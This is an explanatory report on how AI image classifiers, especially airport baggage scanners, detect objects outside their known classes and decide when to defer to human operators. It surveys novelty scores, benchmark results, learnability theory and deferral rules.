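# Human review of objects an AI classifier does not recognise, and when operators should override it

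## What it means for a classifier to meet an unfamiliar object

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture, or an object in it, to one of a list of categories. Carmakers use classifiers to tell pedestrians from lamp posts, and airports use them to find knives in luggage. Engineers train a classifier on labelled examples, whose categories are its known classes. In use, it also encounters novel objects, which belong to no known class, and it may label them wrongly with high confidence. A common safeguard is to send such objects to an operator, a person who can accept or replace the classifier's label while an action still depends on it. This helps only if something alerts the operator to the object and the operator then labels it more accurately than the classifier did.

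At an airport checkpoint, a scanner makes a three-dimensional X-ray image of each bag, and a classifier compares the objects inside with a short list: laptop, phone, power bank, hair dryer, knife, handgun. One passenger has packed a gadget that went on sale last month, with a battery, a motor and a short metal barrel. Nobody trained the classifier on anything like it. The gadget is probably harmless, but the officer at the screen has never seen one either.

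### Scoring against a fixed list

For each object the classifier computes one raw score per known class, which is higher the more the image resembles that class's training examples. Most classifiers then apply a function named softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(class i) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N))

Here sᵢ is the raw score for class i and N is the number of classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The class with the highest value becomes the label.

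Suppose the gadget scores 4 for hair dryer, 3 for power bank and 2 for handgun, with the other classes too far behind to matter. Softmax turns these invented scores into 67%, 24% and 9%, and the label is "hair dryer". If the gadget matched every class much worse, with every score six points lower, the percentages would be the same, because softmax uses only the differences between scores. The percentages therefore don't show whether anything on the list fits well, even if the raw scores do.

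In *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), the softmax formula explicitly gives the probability of a class *given that* the input belongs to one of the known classes. That condition is false for the gadget. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a study of unfamiliar radio signals, makes the same objection to forcing the outputs to sum to one, which is reasonable only if the known classes cover everything that can occur.

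Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low percentages for every class. In their examples, a network labelled a picture of rocks "baseball" and a fish that was not among its classes "hammerhead shark". They argue that a rule that rejects low percentages rejects uncertain predictions, which is different from rejecting unknown classes. Adding a class named "other" works for irrelevant things that engineers already have pictures of, but they cannot collect pictures of everything else.

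The underlying premise, which researchers call the closed-world assumption, is that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the training data (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2021). It fits baggage software poorly because that software recognises few classes of object. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve X-ray datasets, which have between 3 and 21 classes each. Those are research datasets, and commercial scanners may recognise more classes. But according to *STING-BEE* (2025), even methods that learn a threat from a handful of examples remain tied to the labels in their training set.

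### Four reasons why a label may be in doubt

Researchers usually divide departures from the training data into semantic shift, where new categories appear, and covariate shift, where the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the first with a bicycle that a system has no class for, and the second with familiar categories that the system must recognise at night. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses the same division. An operator needs a finer one, because four different problems can cause a doubtful label and they have different remedies.

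The gadget is a novel object. Somebody has to identify it, by opening the bag or asking the passenger, and somebody must later decide whether it should have its own class. More training data would help only after that decision, once people have gathered and labelled examples. Developers try to prepare in advance by using synthetic images. FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned a set of 250 synthetic X-ray images for developers of detection software. Such images can cover rare objects that somebody thought to simulate, but not a gadget that developers don't yet know about.

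An odd instance of a known class is easy to confuse with a novel object. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested 31 airport screeners on prohibited items, half of which came from the screeners' own training system. The other half included an Asian combat knife. The researchers call it novel, but this report counts it as an odd knife because "knife" is a class the classifier already has. Looking more closely for the feature that defines the class, here a blade, shows whether the object belongs to it. More training data helps most with odd instances like this. *STING-BEE* reports that existing baggage methods fail badly on items whose shape and material vary widely within one category, and more varied examples address that problem directly.

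Software may not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar object is a new variant of a known class or belongs to a new class. In *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*, Funk, Lynch and colleagues show a satellite picture in which a detector labelled a bus "Small_Car". Their system also gave the bus a high novelty score, a number meant to be higher the less an input resembles the training data. They read the score as a sign of either a new variant of small car or a new type of vehicle, which left a person to decide between the two.

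When an image is degraded, the object itself may be ordinary. A hair dryer might lie edge-on behind a laptop, or noise might blur its outline. A clearer image resolves the uncertainty, so the officer rotates the image or rescans the bag without the laptop. Training on degraded images makes a classifier better at handling them, as long as they retain enough detail to distinguish one class from another. Degraded images also cause problems for any system that detects novelty. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading detectors relied so heavily on changes in appearance that they could easily mistake altered images of known classes for unfamiliar objects. Different kinds of degradation also need different remedies, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out. Noise, for instance, calls for denoising.

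Finally, the system may recognise a familiar object correctly while its state remains unclear. Takele and colleagues built inert models of bombs inside laptops, phones and pagers, often by removing the battery to make room. The label "laptop" is correct for such a device but does not show whether it contains a bomb. A different measurement, such as swabbing the laptop for traces of explosive, would settle that. More data helps if the state is visible in the image. Takele and colleagues included unmodified devices alongside the altered ones so that a model could learn the difference, which in effect turns the state into a class. They also warn that current dual-energy X-ray machines cannot reliably separate explosives from harmless organic material such as food, and more images from the same machine will not remove that limit. The same difficulty arises in road traffic. In the Austin school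 bus case, the hard part was determining what a bus was doing, not recognising it as a bus.

### Two routes to the operator

A system can send an object to an operator because it does not recognise the object. It does so by raising a flag, which signals that the input should go to a person. Typically the software flags every input whose novelty score exceeds a set value, the threshold. A flag raised on a familiar object is a false flag. Deferral means handing the decision to a person instead of acting on the machine's label. Yang and colleagues describe a driving system that defers in this way, warning the driver and handing over control when it encounters an object that was not in its training data. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier framework for baggage,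 which sent an item to manual review whenever the algorithm was uncertain whether the item was safe.

Airport checkpoints in the United States use another route, the alarm. An alarm names or marks a suspected threat, and a person must confirm it. TSA (2020), the agency that runs the checkpoints, announced scanners that would limit further inspection to items that trigger an alarm. The officer rotates the three-dimensional image on a monitor and, if doubt remains, searches the bag by hand. According to DHS OIG (2021), the agency's 2019 requirements call for software that automatically highlights a region of interest. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* calls such tools diagnostic automation, which supplies alerts and leaves the decision to the screener.

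The question an operator asks depends on whether the object arrives as an alarm or a flag. If the gadget's metal barrel produces a 95% score for "handgun", the officer sees an alarm and asks whether the thing is a gun. Nothing on the screen suggests that the object is unfamiliar to the classifier, or that the 95% means very little. People received this sort of alarm in the Baltimore case, when a camera system mistook a pupil's bag of crisps for a weapon. A flag would have prompted them to ask the more open question of what the object was.

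Neither route catches a novel object that the software takes for something harmless. If the software labels the gadget a hair dryer, it raises no alarm, and without a novelty score there is no flag. Officers who look at every image may still spot it. That chance shrinks under Image on Alarm Only, a procedure in which the officer sees a picture only if the software has raised an alarm. SeeTrue (2026), a vendor of such software, announced that TSA had demonstrated the procedure at Nashville airport, so it is at the trial stage there. In ICAO's *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Use Cases for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026), a paper presented to a regional aviation meeting, the United States promises human oversight of ambiguous situations, but software that confidently labels a novel object does not present it as ambiguous.

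Detection software first picks out the regions that seem to contain an object and then classifies them, so an object it fails to pick out never gets a label. When Funk and colleagues withheld 18 classes from training, their system found none of the 8 helicopters or 18 railway tank cars in the test images. The detector had not picked them out, and the researchers suggest this was probably because the objects were so different from any known class.

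### What the operator decides

Adjudication is the operator's decision to accept a flagged object's label, replace it, or declare the object unknown. An override is an adjudication that replaces the label or stops the action that the label would have led to. An officer who writes "unknown" and holds the bag has therefore overridden the classifier, even if the officer can't identify the object. An officer who has to confirm an alarm has the same choices.

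It matters a great deal whether an operator's inaction stops the system or lets it proceed. When an operator must approve each decision, nothing happens until they do, so an alarmed bag waits on the belt until the officer has dealt with it. An operator who only supervises has to intervene to stop the system, as a driver does when monitoring a self-steering car. People who write about autonomous weapons call the first arrangement "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". A single checkpoint can mix them. Under Image on Alarm Only, a person has to approve the release of an alarmed bag, while the rest pass without anyone's approval.

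Whatever the arrangement, the label is right or wrong and the operator accepts or overrides it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Label right** | The system acts on a correct label | A correct label is lost: the officer dismisses a real handgun as a toy |
| **Label wrong** | The error goes through: the officer confirms the gadget as a handgun | The override stops the error, though the replacement label may also be wrong |

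A novel object always falls in the bottom row, because every label on the list is wrong for it. Accepting a wrong label sometimes does no harm, as when the gadget is harmless and passes as a hair dryer. An operator who accepts a wrong label is over-relying on the classifier only if the information available called for an override. Similarly, an operator who rejects a correct label is under-relying on it only if the information available supported that label.

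### False positives and base rates

The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the target that still trigger the signal. For an alarm, false positives are harmless bags that the machine rejects. For a flag, they are familiar objects that it marks as unfamiliar, which is how Funk and colleagues count them. The same object can cause a false alarm and a correct flag, as the gadget would if it set off a handgun alarm and was also flagged as unfamiliar.

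Huang and colleagues sorted 33,819 baggage images by whether a human and a machine had each judged them correctly. The machine wrongly rejected 4,952 of the 25,192 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of about 20%. Requiring stronger evidence before rejecting a bag would lower that rate but let more prohibited items through. Sterchi and colleagues note that someone who declares every bag suspect catches all the prohibited items but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. In its study of checked-baggage scanning, the National Research Council attributed the many false alarms to TSA's emphasis on missing nothing.

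The share of alarms that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all inputs that contain what the classifier is looking for. About a quarter of the images in Huang and colleagues' set were not harmless. Had the machine caught every one of those, 64% of its alarms would have been correct. If only one bag in a thousand held a prohibited item, the same machine, with the same false-positive rate and still catching everything, would raise almost 200 false alarms for each true one. About half a percent of its alarms would be correct. Real checkpoints are closer to this second case. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threats as so rare that airports insert fictional ones into the images, partly to give screeners some feedback. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* cites work indicating that operators are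 sensitive to the share of alarms that are correct, particularly when base rates are low.

Novel objects and dangerous objects have separate base rates. New gadgets presumably reach airports far more often than new weapons do. An officer could open a hundred bags that were correctly flagged as containing an unfamiliar device and find no threat in any of them.

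## How a classifier can detect that an object is unfamiliar

Every flag depends on a novelty score. Researchers call the task of detecting unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection, and they have proposed dozens of these scores, most of which work with an already trained classifier. Papers usually write the formulas so that a high value means a familiar input. The formulas below reverse the sign where necessary, so that a higher value always means a more novel input.

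Novelty depends on what a system has learned, so an object can be novel to one classifier and familiar to another. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) defines an input's novelty as the lowest of its novelty scores against each known class. By that definition, the gadget in the airport example is unfamiliar only if it is unlike hair dryers, power banks and everything else on the scanner's list.

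### Scores from the classifier's outputs

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, the percentage that the classifier gives to its own label:

novelty = 1 − max p(class i)

It is high when no class gets a high percentage. The energy score also reflects the level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. It is the negative logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by:

novelty = −log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N))

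A classifier with three classes might give one image raw scores of 10, 2 and 1, and another 5, −3 and −4. In both cases the top class leads the others by 8 and 9 points, so its softmax probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁹), or about 0.9995. The energy score, which is the negative of the log-sum-exp of the raw scores, is higher for the second image, at about −5 compared with −10 for the first.

The second image matches even its best class less strongly, which suggests that it may be novel. If almost all familiar images have log-sum-exp values between 9 and 12, a value of 5 is unusual. But a hair dryer half hidden behind a laptop can also produce weak raw scores, and some known classes may have lower scores than others even on ordinary images. Standard training also adjusts a classifier only through its softmax probabilities, so it never directly rewards a high log-sum-exp for familiar images.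 Any difference in log-sum-exp between familiar and novel images is a by-product of training, and engineers have to check on real images that it exists.

### Distance to the training examples

Just before it computes raw scores, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. Distance-based scores measure how far these lie from the features of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the most common version, the Mahalanobis distance:

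novelty = min over classes c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f is the new image's features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix of how much features vary within classes. The inverse of Σ gives less weight to distance in directions where familiar images vary a lot. Suppose hair dryers have a variance of 4 on one feature and 1 on another, and the two are uncorrelated. An image 4 units from the average on the first feature scores 4²/4 = 4, while one 4 units away on the second scores 4²/1 = 16. A simpler alternative, the nearest-neighbour score, is the distance to the k-th closest training image. It works better for a class that has several distinct shapes, such as folding and rigid hair dryers.

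Extreme-value models address the question of how far is too far. Bendale and Boult, whose network called a picture of rocks a baseball, built one named OpenMax. For each class they measured how far correctly classified training images lay from the class average, using raw scores instead of features. They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest of those distances. For a new image at distance d, the curve gives

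r = 1 − exp(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

where τ, λ and κ come from the fit. The value of r is near 0 for an ordinary member of the class and near 1 for an image well beyond the farthest training examples. OpenMax takes roughly the fraction r away from the class's raw score, gives it to an extra class named "unknown", and applies softmax to the enlarged list. The gadget had raw scores of 4 for hair dryer, 3 for power bank and 2 for handgun. If r is 0.9 for hair dryer, and only that class is revised, its score drops to 0.4 and "unknown" gets 3.6. Softmax then gives "unknown" 56% and power bank 31%.

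### Disagreement between models

Engineers can also train several classifiers from different random starting points and compare their predictions. The usual measure of disagreement relies on entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 0.69 when two classes share it equally:

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If one model gives a 100% probability that the gadget is a hair dryer and another gives 100% that it is a power bank, their average prediction is 50% for each. The entropy of that average is 0.69 and each model's own entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both models give each class 50%, the disagreement is 0, because both predictions show the same ambiguity in the image.

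A drawback of this method is that the models become more alike as familiar training data grows, so they also disagree less about novel objects. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that estimated the uncertainty of its final layer. It got worse at detecting novel objects as they gave it more training data.

### What has replaced the early scores

Researchers compare novelty scores mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A score that separates the two perfectly has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%. The second common measure is FPR95, for which lower is better. Li and colleagues define it as the share of novel images the system accepts as familiar when its threshold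 is set to accept 95% of familiar images and wrongly flag the other 5%. Other papers define FPR95 only as the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, which could also mean the share of familiar images flagged when the system catches 95% of novel ones.

OpenMax is now mostly of historical interest. Softmax probability, energy and Mahalanobis distance are still used as baselines, and Li and colleagues say that simple scores such as softmax probability remain highly competitive. ViM, a later method, subtracts a penalty from the log-sum-exp. The penalty is for features that lie outside the directions in which familiar images mainly vary. Newer methods edit the features before computing the energy score. ReAct caps unusually large features, which unfamiliar images often produce. ASH sets most of the smaller features to zero, and SCALE multiplies all the features by a factor computed from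 the image.

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that how well such edits work depends heavily on the network. The tests used classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. SCALE reached an AUROC of 90% on ResNet-50, an older design, but 65% on the newer ConvNeXt-B. The energy score without any editing fell from 84% to 59%. One version of ASH fell from 85% to 17%, meaning it usually ranked familiar images as more novel than novel ones. The paper attributes the failure of the scaling methods to negative feature values, which many newer designs allow.

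The paper's method, RAS, replaces an image's largest feature value with the average largest value in familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. It scored 87% on the older network, ResNet-50, and 85% on the newer one, ConvNeXt-B. This was somewhat less accurate than the other methods on ResNet-50 but far more accurate on ConvNeXt-B. An engineer who updates a scanner's classifier therefore has to test its novelty score again.

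### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models are the larger change. A model such as CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, which its developers trained together on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Both encoders turn their input into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. As *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the model classifies an image by computing its similarity to each of several text labels. Engineers can therefore define the known classes by typing their names, without supplying any training images.

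This alters what "novel" means. A novel object is now one that belongs to no class on the typed list, though the model may have learned a great deal about such objects from captions. *T-QPM* (2026) describes two ways to use this. A method named MCM measures how well the image matches the known class names, much as softmax probability does. NegLabel adds negative labels, words chosen because they are unlike the names of the known classes, and asks which group fits the image better:

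novelty = 1 − K / (K + M)

K is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over the known labels, and M is the same sum over the negative labels. The constant τ controls how sharply the score changes with small differences in similarity. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 10,000 negative labels and sets τ to 0.01.

Suppose an ordinary photograph of the gadget has a similarity of 0.26 to "hair dryer" and 0.28 to the negative label "massage gun", and its similarities to all other labels are too low to matter. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by τ and exponentiating gives a factor of e², so K / (K + M) is about 0.12 and the novelty score is 0.88. The negative label also gives the operator an idea of what the object might be, which an energy score can't do. The example uses a photograph because such models are trained on captioned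 pictures, which probably include few baggage X-rays.

More recent work uses a multimodal language model, which can generate text about images, to help detect unfamiliar objects. *MM-OOD*, the system in *Vision Also You Need* (2026), improved AUROC on objects very different from the known classes by only 0.18 to 0.27 points over an earlier method that also used vision-language models.

### Near, distant and irrelevant novelty

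A novel object is near if it resembles a known class, as a new kind of cordless hair curler resembles a hair dryer, and distant if it resembles no known class, as with a stuffed fish. In benchmarks, according to *COOkeD* (2025), near test sets differ from the familiar images only in their classes, while distant ones also differ in visual style. A good result on distant objects may therefore be partly due to differences in lighting or image quality.

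A novel object doesn't always matter to the operator. A new design of plastic hairbrush may be novel, but it has no bearing on security. In an example from *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022), somebody knocks over a camera, its picture rotates, and the software keeps detecting new classes although people are doing the same things as before. Researchers call this nuisance novelty. The opposite problem is ignored novelty, a term from *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) for a change in the world or in the image that the system doesn't register as new. A checkpoint would have nuisance novelty if a recalibrated scanner made every bag look darker, and ignored novelty if the software took an unfamiliar gadget for an ordinary hair dryer.

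Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag known kinds of objects whose appearance has changed. *COOkeD* treats altered images of known classes as familiar, since the classifier ought to recognise them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors should flag them because the changes can make a network's output unreliable. For an operator, the value of a flag depends on whether the label is still correct. If the classifier labels a darkened hair dryer correctly, flagging it only wastes the operator's time.

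### Detection rates in 2025 and 2026

Two papers give separate results for near and distant objects. *AOE* (2026) includes the softmax baseline, with results averaged over several test sets. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a vision-language detector and reports results for each test set. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Known classes | Detector | Near: AUROC / FPR95 | Distant: AUROC / FPR95 | Source |
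|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax probability | 88% / 48% | 91% / 32% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-100 | Softmax probability | 80% / 55% | 78% / 59% | *AOE* |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision-language | 92% / 37% (CIFAR-100) | 100% / 0% (handwritten digits) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
| CIFAR-100 | Vision-language | 84% / 60% (CIFAR-10) | 100% / 0% (handwritten digits) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |
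| ImageNet | Vision-language | 84% / 61% (NINCO) | 97% / 18% (textures) | *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* |

The vision-language detector separates digits from photographs almost perfectly, but that task is easy. On near objects, its FPR95 is about 60% in two of the three cases. Distant objects are not always easier to detect than near ones, as with the softmax baseline on CIFAR-100. Results also vary between distant sets. With ImageNet again as the known classes, *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 1% on pictures of plants and animals and 38% on textures.

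Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, argue that such tests have become too easy to distinguish between good methods. They built harder tests by splitting closely related classes within a single collection into familiar and novel groups, so Dalmatians might be familiar and Great Pyrenees dogs novel. They ran nine detectors, all using CLIP.

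| Test set | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Distant objects, ImageNet as known classes | 90% | 95% |
| Near objects from other collections | 60% | 83% |
| Closely related ImageNet classes | 67% | 81% |
| The same, with changed styles and image quality | 62% | 75% |
| Animal species in wildlife-camera photographs | 58% | 79% |
| Types of building and land use in satellite images | 51% | 56% |

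None of the nine detectors was best in every test. NegPrompt, which learns its negative descriptions from examples, was the best on closely related ImageNet classes and the worst on wildlife photographs. On satellite images, all nine performed close to chance. CLIP without extra training also named the right known class in only about a fifth of those images, so it had little basis for recognising objects outside the known classes. Baggage X-rays may differ just as much from CLIP's training pictures, so a good result on web photographs is weak evidence that a detector will work on scanner images.

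These benchmarks do not record whether a novel object would matter to a user. The closest substitute is a test in which detectors must accept known classes in altered styles and flag only new classes. In one such test, *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 59% for the energy score and 66% for MCM. Its own method, which compares the parts of an object and how they fit together, reaches about 80% but processes only about one image a second, against 89 for MCM. That delay might be acceptable for screening bags on a belt, but not in a moving car. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) changed the conditions for familiar and novel images alike, as a change in the weather would. The existing methods that rely on information from the training data fell to around 50%.

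The benchmarks can be faulty too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 33% on a set of scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as novel although both the classifier and the detector had learned from memos. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 91%. A check of 24 standard benchmark pairs suggested that this mistake is not common in them. But the paper also cites Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that in some widely used test sets more than half of the supposedly novel images showed objects from known classes. They built NINCO, the near set in the first table, as a hand-cleaned replacement.

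### When novelty detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether a procedure can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They counted the task as learnable if, as training examples accumulate, the procedure's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold in every situation within a specified range, whatever the novel inputs turn out to be. They proved that in several settings no procedure can meet this standard.

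The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose some gadgets produce exactly the same X-ray image as some hair dryers. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar objects, and one that flags everything makes none on novel objects, but no rule does both. The best compromise depends on how common the gadgets are, and familiar training examples contain no information about that. In the extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), the researchers express the requirement as an equation:

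best error on the mixture = (1 − α) × best error on familiar inputs + α × best error on novel inputs

Here α is the share of novel inputs. In this example, with overlap, the right-hand side is zero but the left-hand side is not, so detection is not learnable.

Even without the overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for models of limited capacity, including ordinary neural networks, if the range of possible inputs is infinite. Under the theorems, detection can still be learned in narrower conditions. One condition is that a single rule must come close to the lowest possible error on both the familiar inputs and every kind of novel input that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues say that detection is learnable for images when novel images clearly differ from familiar ones in both class and style, as in distant novelty. They advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

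*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about improving an existing score, which is that no revision that changes the ranking of images can help on all data. Suppose the old score rated image y as more novel than image x, and the new score reverses only those two images. If all familiar objects look like x and all novel ones look like y, the new score does worse.

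Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the theory is too pessimistic about practice. They let the number of training examples needed vary from one situation to another, with no common upper limit. Detection then becomes learnable if familiar and novel inputs are always separated by more than some fixed distance. Their procedure accepts an input only if no permitted set of novel inputs could contain it. With a fixed gap, this means accepting any input within that distance of a training example, which is close to the nearest-neighbour score. Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth distribution. But they also strengthen one of the negative results by proving that a lack of overlap is not enough on its own, even under their looser definition. Their reply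 therefore helps most with objects that are far from anything familiar, because nobody can guarantee a minimum distance between a new gadget and a familiar object such as a hair dryer.

### Whether the scores measure novelty at all

Li and colleagues raise another objection, which would apply even if novel and familiar objects never looked alike. Like Bendale and Boult, they argue that softmax and energy scores measure uncertainty between known labels, which is different from novelty. They add that distance scores measure only whether an image's features are unusual, not whether the image came from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog, because it never had to learn features that distinguish aeroplanes from animals.

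They tested both parts of the claim. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%. To test scores based on outputs, they chose ImageNet photographs that contained several known objects, so more than one label was right. The classifiers were uncertain about these photographs, and the scores separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 models, the average FPR95 of output-based scores was over 60%, so most novel images passed as familiar.

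The researchers estimated how much of the error better scores could remove. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which a real detector could not do because nobody has the novel images in advance. Any error that remained came from features that did not separate the two groups. On a difficult near set, this error was still above 5% for the largest model they tried, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data. Existing scores did worse than this classifier. With Mahalanobis distance, keeping only the most useful features raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the useful features differed from one set of novel objects to the next.

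Training a classifier on examples of "other" objects may not help it detect different kinds of unfamiliar object. Li and colleagues trained one on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other" but failed on hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outside images improved detection on most tests. However, it also cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%, which makes it a poor choice for a scanner that must handle cluttered bags.

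Correcting the benchmarks did not close the gap that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 clean tests, a simple classifier that had seen labelled novel examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector trained only on familiar examples matched it. Faulty benchmarks can still explain other apparent failures. In the memo example, which Balachandran offers as a complement to the argument, a corrected test removed most of the apparent failure.

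Vision-language models provide a stronger reply, because the objection applies most strongly to a classifier trained only to separate its known classes. Training on captions encourages a model to distinguish dogs from cats, even if only cats are on the operator's list. Li and colleagues themselves accept that extensive pre-training generally helps. However, negative labels resemble the "other" class in their experiment, and presumably work only if some of them describe something like the new object. Noda and colleagues' results on satellite images suggest that the advantage disappears when the images are unlike those the model was trained on.

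A score can also be useful without measuring novelty directly, provided it ranks most novel objects above most familiar ones. In ordinary photographs, current detectors do this well for novel objects that are very different from the familiar classes, but much less well for those that resemble them. A low novelty score is therefore weak evidence that the gadget really is a hair dryer.

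## Which objects to send to an operator

A novelty score only ranks objects. Someone still has to decide how high a score justifies taking up an operator's time, and that depends on what mistakes cost and on how good the operator is. In general, a system should defer when

machine's expected loss > cost of review + operator's expected loss

The expected loss of a decision is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability, added up over all the mistakes. In the airport example, the classifier labelled the gadget a hair dryer, with probabilities of 67% for hair dryer, 24% for power bank and 9% for handgun. This example assumes that these percentages are correct, that a review counts as a loss of 1 and a missed handgun as a loss of 1,000, and that confusing a power bank with a hair dryer does no harm. Acting on the label then has an expected loss of 0.09 × 1,000, or 90. If the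 officer misses one handgun in ten, sending the gadget for review has an expected loss of 9, plus 1 for the review itself, so the system should defer to the officer. Under these assumptions, it should defer whenever the probability of a handgun exceeds about 0.11%.

### Chow's rule

The classic version comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Every mistake costs 1 and every rejection costs a fixed amount c, so the classifier should decline to answer when

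1 − max p(class i) > c

If c is 0.2, the classifier keeps only labels with a probability of at least 80%. Above that threshold, the exact probability doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The gadget's label has a probability of only 67%, so the gadget goes to an officer.

Chow's rule rejects as few inputs as possible for any given error rate if the probabilities are right, but in practice a classifier only estimates them. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, credits Fumera, Roli and Giacinto with an early proposal to use several thresholds instead of one when the probabilities contain errors. For example, a scanner might require a probability of 99% for "hair dryer" but only 80% for "laptop" if its probabilities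 for hair dryers tend to be too high.

### Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

A fixed c also treats the operator as equally good at everything. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced it with the loss from the person's own decision. In their method, learning to defer, training minimises the loss of the whole system:

system loss = (1 − s) × loss of the classifier's label + s × loss of the person's decision

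Here s is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. They proved that this is equivalent to using a fixed cost if the person's loss is the same on every input. They illustrate the difference with a model that is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A fixed-cost rule passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide, however uncertain it is.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule for the case where every mistake costs 1 and reviews are free. It is to defer when

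max p(class i) ≤ p(operator is right)

With a review cost of c, the operator's chance of being right has to exceed the classifier's by at least c. To learn the rule, a developer needs training images that come with both the true class and the operator's answer. The classifier gets one extra raw score, for "defer", and applies softmax to the longer list. Training then minimises

loss = −log p(true class) − [operator was right] × log p(defer)

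where the square bracket is 1 for images that the operator got right and 0 for the others. Suppose that 60% of images of a certain kind show hair dryers and 40% show power banks, and that officers identify 80% of them correctly. The loss is lowest when the softmax values are in the proportion 60 : 40 : 80, which gives 33% for hair dryer, 22% for power bank and 44% for "defer". The image therefore goes to an officer. If officers got only half of such images right, the values would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the label "hair dryer" would stand.

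Training the classifier first and comparing its confidence with the operator's record afterwards can fail where training it together with the deferral rule succeeds. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the images form two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. An expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can be fitted to the smaller group and do well there, while the expert handles the larger one. This advantage should shrink as classifiers become more capable. The example also depends on unlimited expert time, since the expert reviews most of the images, which is more than the operators at any checkpoint could manage.

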